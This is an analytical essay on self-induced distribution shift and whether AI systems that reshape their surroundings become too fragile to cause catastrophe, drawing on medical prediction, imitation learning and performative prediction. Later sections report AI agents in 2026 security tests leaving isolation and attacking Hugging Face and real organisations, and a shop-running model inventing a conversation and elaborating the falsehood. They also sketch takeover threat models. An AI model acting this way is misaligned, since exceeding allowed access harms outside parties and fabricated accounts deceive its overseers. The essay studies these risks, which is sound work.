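# Self-induced distribution shift: whether AI systems that change their own surroundings become fragile, and whether that limits catastrophe

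## The argument and the terms it needs

Self-induced distribution shift happens when an AI system changes its surroundings so that its later inputs differ from the data it learned from. When a hospital, website or bank uses a model, the model's outputs change what patients, readers or traders do, and patterns in the old data may no longer hold. This effect is also part of an argument about catastrophe, which here means civilisation-scale harm such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The argument is that an AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe would change the world so much along the way that its training would no longer fit, and it would break down before the catastrophe happened.

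A medical case from the 1990s illustrates most parts of the argument. Researchers were comparing machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, at a time when about one in ten did. *Transparent ML* (2017), a set of slides by Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on the project, describes the intended use. Doctors would admit high-risk patients to hospital and send low-risk patients home with antibiotics and advice to call if they felt no better. One method produced readable if-then rules, including a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

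The doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real. Caruana retold their explanation in the talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Asthmatics pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so they admit these patients at once, sometimes straight to intensive care, and treat them aggressively. The treatment worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other patients.

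If a hospital follows the model and sends its asthmatics home, they lose the care that made the prediction true. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) point out in *The risks of risk assessment* that such patients will probably do worse than the model predicts. They call this the prediction paradox, in which a prediction that guides treatment can invalidate itself by changing that treatment. Caruana's group did not risk using its most accurate models, which were neural networks, and instead used logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

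The model was right about the hospital it learned from. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) attributes the problem to a mismatch between the data, which could show how likely a patient was to survive with the usual inpatient care, and the doctors' question, which was how likely the patient was to survive at home. The researchers who built the 1997 version of the model had openly assumed that the two probabilities would be similar for patients with a low risk of dying in hospital, but they are very different for asthmatics.

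The same structure appears in a slower, less dramatic case. British doctors help decide who should start on statins by using QRISK3, a model that estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Van Geloven and colleagues note that its developers ignored the statins that people in the original data began taking during those ten years. A patient may therefore get a low score partly because similar patients later took statins. If a doctor withholds statins because of that score, the patient goes without the treatment that helped lower it.

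### Kinds of shift

Some notation makes the definitions exact. Let x stand for a model's inputs (a patient's age, history and test results) and y for the outcome it predicts (whether the patient dies). The training data have a distribution P(x, y), which describes how often each combination occurs, and it splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) describes which inputs occur, and P(y | x) describes how outcomes depend on them. Distribution shift is any change in P(x, y), the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, between the data a system learned from and the data it later meets. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), and concept shift is a change in P(y | x). *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) illustrates both with content recommendation. A media outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract readers with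 extreme views and drive moderates away. This changes the mix of users, so it is covariate shift. A reader who sees a fake news story tends to find it more credible afterwards, and presumably more interesting. This changes how the same user responds, so it is concept shift.

The pneumonia case is a concept shift. The same sorts of patients keep arriving in the same proportions, but a given patient's chance of survival has changed because treatment has changed, and treatment was never among the model's inputs. A hospital that monitored only the characteristics of arriving patients would not detect the shift until it looked at death rates.

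Self-induced shift is distribution shift caused by a system's own outputs or actions. Krueger and colleagues, who coined the name "auto-induced distributional shift", contrast it with shift that would have happened anyway. Their example of the latter is a crash-prediction model trained on summer data and then used when roads are snowy, since the snow would have fallen with or without the model. A shift is therefore self-induced if it would not have occurred without the system.

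The test is hard to apply. If a hospital adopts a risk model in the same winter that a more severe strain of pneumonia arrives, its death rate reflects both, and separating the two effects requires a comparable hospital that didn't use the model. The test is even harder to apply when many AI systems act at once, because most of the change that any one of them encounters may come from the others. Whether that change counts as self-induced depends on whether "self" refers to a single system or the whole population of them.

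The distinction matters because self-induced shift should tend to grow with a system's influence. A model that nobody consults does not change its surroundings. Ordinary distribution shift, such as snowfall, happens regardless of how much influence a crash predictor has. An argument that power undermines itself needs shift to grow with power, so it cannot rest on ordinary distribution shift.

But a system that causes a change is, at least in principle, well placed to anticipate it. Van Geloven and colleagues use this fact in their proposed remedy for medicine, which is to build models that estimate a patient's outcome under each available treatment, such as the risk if admitted and the risk if sent home. The doctor's choice does not make such a model wrong, because the model already covers both choices.

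Building one takes more than adding a column for treatment to the data. A New Zealand study called PREDICT, with records from over 400,000 people, included blood-pressure medication as an input to its model of cardiovascular risk. For one example patient, a woman who smokes and takes the medication, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. If the entry is changed to "no medication", the predicted risk falls to 8%. The medication itself is very unlikely to cause the higher risk. Earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model left out, probably led doctors to prescribe the medication and also raised the patients' risk. So a model can include the relevant action among its inputs and still give a badly wrong estimate of the action's effect.

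Self-induced shift is not always harmful. Krueger and colleagues describe a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. When a driver brakes in response and avoids the crash, the prediction turns out false because the system worked. Acting on the pneumonia model's predictions would also make them false, but it would cause deaths, whereas the collision warnings prevent them. Because a system's accuracy can differ from its usefulness, the claim that it "performs badly after the shift" is incomplete unless it specifies what the system does badly.

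A system is brittle if it performs well on familiar inputs and much worse after a modest shift. The definition specifies a modest shift because almost anything fails if the world changes enough. A system that survives moderate change and collapses only under upheaval is therefore not brittle. The argument about catastrophe could in principle apply to fairly robust systems, if the changes they cause are large enough. Brittleness makes the argument easier because less change would suffice.

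### Why shift usually counts as a danger

Most writing on AI safety treats distribution shift as a source of risk. *Distributional shifts*, a topic page on the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, explains why. Deep neural networks perform well on average as long as their inputs are statistically similar to their training data. The concern is that, as inputs become less similar, catastrophic behaviour that was very rare in training will stop being rare.

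The usual argument starts with training, which adjusts a network's internal settings until its outputs satisfy the developers' goal on the training examples. The network may do this by relying on a superficial correlation that holds only in those examples. For instance, a chatbot trained in a blunt online community will seem rude in a politer one. Today someone notices the problem, collects new examples and retrains the chatbot, so trial and error mostly works.

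The worry is about a later stage, when AI systems do most of the world's intellectual work, including research. They would then act in situations that no developer had prepared them for, and their inventions would change the world faster than before, moving it ever further from their training data. Humans would have less oversight of the systems, and any company or country that switched them off would fall behind those that kept using them. If the systems' behaviour drifted away from what humans want under these conditions, people could lose all control over what happens.

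This danger story and the hopeful one both begin with powerful AI changing the world in ways that take it outside its training. In the danger story, systems stay competent but their behaviour goes astray. One form of this is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. In the hopeful story, systems also lose their skills. The definition of distribution shift does not settle which of these failures happens, or which happens first.

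### The five premises

Nobody appears to have published the hopeful argument in full. The five steps below are a reconstruction, and the writers mentioned hold only the parts attributed to them.

1. A system able to cause a catastrophe would change the world greatly.
2. That change would take the system outside its training data.
3. Outside its training data, the system would perform badly.
4. It could not correct itself in time.
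5. Its failure would reduce the harm and not add to it.

In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, the philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors analyse a two-premise case for existential risk: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The five-step argument is compatible with the first premise. It is an objection to the second, on the grounds that using such power ruins the fit between a system and its surroundings.

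Describing a system as able to cause a catastrophe but bound to fail at it seems contradictory, so "able" has to mean something like "would succeed if the world did not change". The argument is then coherent, but it depends heavily on timing, which first becomes a problem in premise 1. Any catastrophe trivially changes the world a great deal, so the premise helps only if much of the change comes before the harm. An AI system that took over more and more of an economy across a decade would alter its surroundings greatly before any final disaster. One that helped somebody design and release a single pathogen might alter almost nothing until people fell ill, and by then its continued competence would hardly matter. Evidence on this premise would come from tracing particular routes to catastrophe step by step, and from measuring how much existing systems change their surroundings as their reach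 grows.

Some routes to catastrophe may involve no single world-changing system. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes an "accumulative" path, in which locally significant disruptions by AI gradually weaken democratic institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock sets off cascading failures. Premise 1 does not cover a catastrophe with many small contributors.

Premise 2 can fail even when the world changes a lot, because a system receives only a narrow slice of the world as input. A program that repairs software sees files and error messages, and an economic upheaval might reach it only as different file names. Training data can also already cover a good deal of upheaval, since people have written at length about wars, crashes and epidemics. Evidence on the premise would come from comparing the data a system meets with its training data, both when the system acts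 and when it doesn't. The comparison has to include outcomes as well as inputs, or it will miss cases like the asthmatics.

Premise 3 has the clearest published support from a sceptic of AI catastrophe. The pseudonymous writer titotal, a computational physicist, argues in *The bullseye framework* that developers will remove the flaws that matter for a system's main job and leave the others. Bobby Fischer, for example, believed conspiracy theories that never hurt his chess. On this view, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the range of a human mind, should be most flawed at things nobody built it to do. In the discussion under another essay, *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, titotal accepted a reader's summary that an AI's ability to achieve its goals will generalise poorly beyond its training, just as its good behaviour will.

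That is close to premise 3, but in titotal's version the system attempts a task it has not practised, in a world that may not have changed at all, and self-induced shift plays no part. One reader replied to *The bullseye framework* that developers will deliberately train general systems in strategic planning, cybersecurity, engineering and the running of large organisations, so the skills needed to take control would not be unfamiliar. This is a good answer to a claim about unpractised tasks, but a weaker one to the claim that practised skills stop working once the system has rearranged the organisations and machines it practised on.

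The argument is also missing from Grace's (2022) *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. The paper collects a long list of gaps in the case for existential risk, but none is that a powerful system would undo its own competence by changing the world. Her nearest remark is that a system made of a huge number of if-then reflexes might tidy a house dependably but should not be expected to pursue its objective reliably in novel circumstances. She makes no such claim about systems that plan and search for new routes to a goal.

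To test premise 3 properly, experimenters would need to vary the size of a shift and measure how far performance falls on the abilities a catastrophe would require. Showing a drop in predictive accuracy would not be enough, as the collision alarm illustrates. It would also help to score skill and good behaviour separately, because a single overall score could hide the case in the danger story, where a system loses its restraint before it loses its skill.

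Premise 4 concerns how fast the world changes relative to how fast the system can adapt. The system's speed depends heavily on its sample efficiency, which is how little new data it needs to reach a given level of performance. In *The bullseye framework*, titotal argues that self-correction can never be perfect because the correction process is itself flawed. For example, a reasoner who is almost certain that the earth is flat may respond to contrary evidence by inventing ever more elaborate conspiracies. This is reasonable, but the five-step argument requires correction to be too slow or too poor to matter, and a system could remain wrong about many things while correcting the few errors that affect its plans. Developers can also correct the system. A company that retrains its model whenever performance drops also restores any dangerous abilities the model had lost.

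Premise 5 requires a failing system to do less damage than a working one. But the pneumonia model would have failed in exactly the way premises 2 and 3 describe, and asthmatics would have died at home as a result. The premise seems most plausible when the harm depends on a long plan that a hostile system must carry out competently, and titotal adds that failed attempts would warn people. It seems least plausible when people depend on the system, or when, as in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the institutions around it are already so weak that a modest shock could bring them down. Incident records could help test the premise if they show whether a malfunction stopped the harm or caused it.

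Even if every premise is usually true, the argument is less reassuring when many such systems exist, because one exception could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 100 catastrophe-capable systems has a 99% chance of breaking down before it causes one, independently of the others. The chance that all of them break down in time is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Systems with a common design would tend to fail together, which raises that figure, up to 99% if they always did. So powerful systems can tend to be fragile and still pose a lot of risk, and anyone using the argument for reassurance has to say how many systems and how many attempts they are assuming.

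The argument faces two central objections. Against premise 4, several of titotal's readers replied that capable systems adapt, so an AGI would know its weaknesses, avoid plans that exposed them, and learn what it lacked before taking the risk. Against premise 3, a system may benefit from the shift it causes, since it can predict people better by making them more predictable, an effect that Krueger and colleagues produced in small experiments in 2020.

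## How an agent's own mistakes change what it sees next

The fastest self-induced shift happens within a single run of an agent, an AI system that takes many actions in a row towards a goal. Each action changes the situation in which the agent takes the next one. After a mistake, the agent may face a situation that was not in its training data, where further mistakes are more likely. This can happen within seconds because it does not require a company to retrain the system or customers to change their habits. Single runs are therefore convenient for testing premises 3 and 4, which hold that a system performs badly outside its training data and cannot correct itself in time.

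Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, demonstrated the problem with the racing game Super Tux Kart. A person steered a kart around a track that floats in space, and a simple program learned to copy the steering from the image on the screen. This is imitation learning, where a system learns to choose the action an expert would choose. When the program drove by itself, it fell off the track. Extra laps from the human driver did not help, because they were all much alike and the program learned very little from them about recovering from its own errors.

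The same thing happened in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The expert always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The learner sometimes failed to jump in time and got stuck against the obstacle because it had no example of what to do there. This is covariate shift, since the right action in each situation stays the same.

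### Why the damage can grow with the square of the run

The standard result comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let ε be the probability that the learner departs from the expert's choice in the situations the expert gets into. Each step costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and J is the expected total cost of a run. Then

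J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

At each of the T steps, the learner has a chance of about ε of leaving the expert's path. In the worst case, it never returns and incurs the maximum loss on every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Theensuing extra loss is on the order of T × ε × T = T²ε. If mistakes didn't affect later inputs, the extra loss would be only Tε.

With an error rate ε of one in a thousand, a run of T = 100 steps and constants set to one, the quadratic bound allows an extra cost of 100² × 0.001 = 10, while the linear bound allows 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Each step has a cost of at most 1, so the total cannot exceed T, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) therefore states the quadratic bound as the smaller of T and T²ε. At this error rate, T²ε equals T at 1,000 steps, and in longer runs the bound no longer rules out failure at every step.

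An upper bound describes the worst case, and actual learners may do much better. But Ross and colleagues also quote an example by Kääriäinen in which mistakes do compound. A program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. During training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous prediction. For ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the program always received the correct previous item.

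### Learning to recover

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first imitates the expert's demonstrations as before. Then it acts by itself, and the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The method adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains a new learner on all of it, and repeats. The data then include the edge of the track and the wrong side of the obstacle. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

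With DAgger the bound becomes, apart from an added constant,

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here ε is the error rate in the situations the learner brings about. The new term u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. When the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and does not depend on T, and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the run. With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, the extra cost is 0.1.

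If even a perfect expert cannot undo a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to T²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* constructs worst cases like this, where consulting the expert during training brings no improvement over plain imitation. In the racing game, the software put the kart back in the middle of the track after every fall, but a trading system that has lost its capital has no such reset.

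DAgger also needs an expert who knows the right action in the situations the learner creates. Such an expert is easy to find for driving a go-kart, but would be much harder to find for a system that had reorganised an economy, because nobody would have experience of the result.

Even with plain imitation, errors need not grow quadratically with the length of the run. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses learners that minimise log loss, a training score that heavily penalises giving the expert's actual choice a low probability. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the squared distance between the learner's distribution over whole runs and the expert's is at most 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n, where n is the number of demonstrated runs, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Run length does not appear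 in the bound, partly because each longer run supplies more data. How quickly errors compound therefore depends on the training method, the data and whether mistakes are reversible, and T²ε is a poor forecast for any particular system.

The effect of a learner's mistakes also depends on how much of its input it produces. Ross and colleagues tested handwriting recognition, where the program uses its guess at one letter to help read the next. Training with correct previous letters gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. The gain was small, and they note that the previous letter is only a small part of the input. The image of the current letter doesn't depend on earlier guesses.

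### LeCun's argument about long outputs

At the other extreme, a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In a 2023 talk, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that this dooms such models. His formula, reproduced in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, assumes that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that errors are independent. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct about 37% of the time.

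This formula has no distribution shift, because the error rate is the same at step 100 as at step 1. Long answers fail only because they give more chances for error and a single error is fatal. In the imitation result, the error rate can also rise after a mistake. People who discuss LeCun's argument tend to conflate the two problems. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* quotes a reader who defends LeCun with a chess example. A model analysing a game writes that a queen has been captured when it hasn't, an error not found in chess books. The model then continues as if the queen were gone, and its next moves make even less sense. The reader's proposed fix, a huge collection of model mistakes with human corrections, is essentially DAgger, but he thinks nobody will ever assemble such a collection.

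LeCun's version assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that no error is ever repaired (Miranda, 2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*). LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

Dropping the third assumption changes the numbers a lot. Suppose that an agent notices nine errors in ten and redoes the faulty step once, with the usual 99% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability

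0.99 + (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.99891

and 100 steps succeed with probability 0.99891^100, or about 90%. The repair is not a complete answer to LeCun, though. At 1,000 steps the figure is down to about 34%, because one error in ten still gets through and counts as fatal. A fixed rate of immediate repair stretches the run roughly ninefold and leaves the exponential decline in place.

The decline goes away only if an agent can also recover later from errors it missed at the time. Miranda proposes modeling this as a process that moves between on track and off track, with some chance of returning at every step. If the chance of slipping at each step is 1% and the chance of returning is 10%, the process spends about 91% of its time on track however long it runs. Miranda offers this as a hypothesis to test against data, particularly for systems with an outside checker, such as software that verifies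 each line of a proof.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the assumption that every token carries the same risk of error. They cite measurements suggesting that about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend heavily on distant context, and they argue that errors on the rest hardly matter. But concentrating the same expected number of errors on fewer tokens does not improve the odds of success. Suppose a text of 100 tokens has one expected error, and all the risk falls on nine key tokens. Each of those then has an error rate of about 11%, and the chance of getting all nine right is about 35%, slightly worse than LeCun's 37%. Their argument therefore depends on a further hypothesis that the number of key decisions grows more slowly than the text, perhaps up to a ceiling. They say they have not fitted the model to data.

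In the discussion under *Contra LeCun*, the writer Gwern gave the simpler reply that models visibly correct themselves. A model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. LeCun's defender answered that the text could still drift ever further from anything humans write. That seems correct, but such a text can still reach the right answer, which is what matters for most purposes.

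### Do models make more errors after seeing their own?

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task to test whether the error rate really rises. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model had all the knowledge it needed and no planning to do, so any errors came from carrying out the steps.

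The tested models came from two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and were told to answer directly, without written reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

The researchers scored each turn by whether the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an old error did not count again. Accuracy still fell as runs went on. Either the growing length of the conversation or the model's own past errors might have confused it. To separate these explanations, the researchers rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

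Both explanations were partly right. When the record contained no errors, smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, while very large ones, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed close to perfect. But as the share of wrong answers in the record rose, accuracy fell in the large models too. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

They suggest a different explanation from the one for the kart's failure. A language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and after a string of wrong sums the most likely continuation is arguably another wrong sum. On this account, the model makes mistakes because it follows the pattern in its input too well. That would explain why making the model larger doesn't help, since larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

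Reasoning did remove the effect, at least in the models Sinha and colleagues tested. Versions of Qwen3 trained through reinforcement learning to think before answering were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong record as with a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that such training rewards success at the task over plausible continuation. They also found that the models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, and the set-up deleted the reasoning from previous turns. So the models may avoid the effect partly by ignoring the past, which is harmless when only the latest total matters but isn't possible for an agent halfway through a building project, which has to work with what it has already built.

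Weaker remedies did not work as well. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking models to recheck their totals on every turn helped the Gemma models early on but filled their context windows sooner, and the Qwen thinking models often failed at the recheck itself, sometimes because of arithmetic mistakes. These failures illustrate titotal's point that a correction process has its own flaws.

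The task is artificial, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three more realistic tests of agents. They judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household). Typically, an agent kept repeating a search that had already failed. These percentages are rough because they depend on judging which annotations fit.

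### Running a business, and working for hours

*Vending-Bench* (Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, 2025) tests whether agents remain coherent over long periods. An agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and keeping enough cash. Each task is simple, but performance often deteriorated over a long run. Some agents misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, then got stuck in loops and rarely recovered. These breakdowns did not tend to happen when the model's context window filled up, so running out of memory is probably not the main cause.

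*AutoVend* (2026), which describes a newer test of the same kind, reports that a successor, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and that its Arena version has several agents compete, each running one machine. In the Arena, an agent also has to deal with changes that its rivals cause. *AutoVend* points out that in all these tests it is hard to tell from the final result why an agent succeeded or failed. An agent that goes bankrupt may have placed one fatal order, or it may have made a small error that led to worse ones.

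In 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in the company's office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The model lost money, partly by selling goods below cost. It also invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of its restocking partner. When someone pointed this out, it added to the story, and the next day it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer. It went back to normal only after settling on the false explanation that the episode was an April Fool's joke. This looks very much like an agent building on its own error, although it also recovered by accident. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that newer models with better tools had mostly ended the losses. Since the models and the tools both changed, we can't tell which made the difference.

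METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, has the longest series of measurements. Its "50% time horizon" is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. A review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that METR pays people to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. *METR Time Horizons* reports that a revised version published in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones. On this version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had one of 320 minutes. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

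The exact values are uncertain. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* quotes METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on the older set of tasks, which was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too short to measure it. As of early October, METR does not seem to have published a figure for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model since September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough outside estimate of 15 to 40 minutes, but it covers the model working without written reasoning and on a different set of tasks, so it is not comparable with METR's estimates.

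A 50% success rate is also a low standard for important work. METR found that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. If the model had failed at a constant rate per minute of task length, as in LeCun's formula, the 80% figure would have been about 44 minutes. GPT-5 therefore failed more often on short tasks than the formula predicts from its results on long ones. Snowballing errors alone would have the opposite effect, because the model would rarely fail early in a task and would fail much more often later. It is more likely that some tasks are hard for the model regardless of length, although a mixture of easy and hard tasks could also hide some snowballing.

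Even with these reservations, an increase from one hour to at least 16 in little more than a year is hard to reconcile with the idea that compounding errors severely limit what agents can do. Models now routinely build on their own earlier work for long stretches, so they must be catching many of their mistakes. But METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software jobs. An agent has to work with the code it wrote an hour ago, but it doesn't face customers or competitors who have changed their behaviour in response to its actions. The tasks also don't isolate how fast an agent can learn something new from little data.

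### Agents outside their test settings

In 2026, agents also acted effectively on real computer systems that their developers never meant them to touch. METR's independent investigation, published in August, describes a July security test of OpenAI agents that was meant to stay isolated. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anadolu Agency reported in July that, according to Anthropic, Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

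These incidents count against a strong form of premise 3, in which leaving the intended setting is enough to make a system incompetent. The OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so much of what they read must have come from one another. They remained competent in the new setting but did not stay within the limits their developers had intended, which is closer to the danger story than to the hopeful one.

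These incidents are much weaker evidence about large shifts. The agents worked with ordinary computers and software, which probably resembled a lot of their training data, and their actions did not transform the world they had to keep working in. Incidents also become known mostly when an agent succeeds at something, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents succeed. A takeover would require far more, including continued success against people who had noticed and were trying to stop it.

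## What happens when a model is retrained on data it has influenced

Self-induced shift can also build up over months as users respond to a model. A company deploys a model, collects data that include people's responses to it, and trains the next model on those data. Retraining is the usual remedy for distribution shift, but if the model caused the shift, its replacement will cause another, and the process may never end.

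Economists had this worry long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it described and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave a partial answer. They showed that if the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome depends on the published forecast without sudden jumps, then at least one forecast comes true after publication. This is because a graph of the outcome against the forecast is an unbroken line from the left edge of a square to the right edge, and it must touch the diagonal, where the two are equal. The theorem does not provide a way to find that forecast.

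### The loop in symbols

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) brought the problem into machine learning. Prediction is performative when deploying the model changes the data it is judged on. In the paper's opening example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for the model's adjustable numbers. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of inputs and outcomes that follows from deploying θ. In ordinary machine learning, D would be the same for every θ. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) scores the model's error on one data point z. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

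PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ matters twice, through the predictions and through the data. Retraining ignores the second effect. It takes the data produced under the current model θₜ as given and finds the best fit to them:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has influenced returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

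### When retraining settles down

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. It uses three constants.

- ε is the sensitivity of the population. It limits how far the data move for each unit of change in the model. The distance between two sets of data is the least average distance by which one would have to shift the points of one set to turn it into the other.
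- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves. If β is large, a small change in the data can push training strongly in a new direction.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, meaning a minimum curvature. If γ is large, the loss rises steeply on both sides of the best fit, so a push of a given strength moves the best fit only a little.

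Retraining converges if ε < γ/β. If two deployed models differ by a distance d, the data they produce differ by at most εd. The slopes of the loss then differ by at most βεd, and the two retrained models differ by at most (εβ/γ)d. When ε < γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below 1, so each round of retraining shrinks the gap. After t rounds, the model's distance from the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵗ times its starting distance.

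A formula from one of their proofs illustrates this. Suppose a company forecasts the weekly sales of a product, in thousands, with a single number θ. Shops stock and display more of the product when the forecast is higher, so average sales are 1 + εθ. If the company measures error by squared distance, the forecast that best fits the new data is their average, so retraining sets θₜ₊₁ = 1 + εθₜ. For this loss β equals γ, so the condition is ε < 1.

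| Round | Forecast, ε = 0.5 | Forecast, ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 5.37 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 25.96 |

With ε = 0.5, the forecasts approach 2, which is stable because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. With ε = 1.2, the forecasts grow without limit. A fixed point still exists at −5, since 1 + 1.2 × (−5) = −5, but a company cannot sell a negative number of products, and the forecast's distance from that point grows by 20% every round.

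Even the runaway case is less disastrous than it looks. In round 3 the company forecasts 3.64 and sells 5.37, so the forecast is about 32% too low. The shortfall keeps growing in later rounds, but as a share of sales it falls towards one sixth. Real sales would also have a limit. If the product has at most 10,000 buyers a week, the forecast reaches that limit in round 7 and is exactly right from then on. A learner can be unstable in the theorem's sense and still be useful, or its instability can end when its predictions can no longer change the outcome.

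People's responses to a prediction can also move the outcome in the opposite direction. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, give the example of travel times, where a forecast of a fast trip attracts drivers and slows the road. In the sales formula, a negative coefficient represents this effect. At −0.5 the forecasts swing back and forth and settle at two thirds, and at −1.2 the swings get wider.

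The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk would have failed in another way if a hospital had followed its predictions and retrained it only on the latest patients. The hospital sends asthmatics home, more of them die, and the next model rates them as high-risk. The hospital then admits them all, they do well, and the following model rates them as low-risk again. Perdomo and colleagues use a simplified version of this loop, in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. The 1954 theorem doesn't apply because the response jumps at the cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that such jumps are common, for instance when schools give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance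 of graduating falls below a set level.

The condition is tight, because some constructed cases fail as soon as ε reaches γ/β. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that the same threshold applies to gradient descent, which adjusts the model in small steps instead of refitting it completely each time. But a particular system may settle even when ε is well above the threshold. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank scoring 18,357 people from a real credit dataset, who adjust three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. By their calculation, the theorem guaranteed convergence under full retraining only at ε = 0.01, the lowest sensitivity they tried. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, adapted the same simulation and still saw convergence at ε = 25. Accuracy also recovered well before the model stopped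 changing.

### Why a stable model need not be a good one

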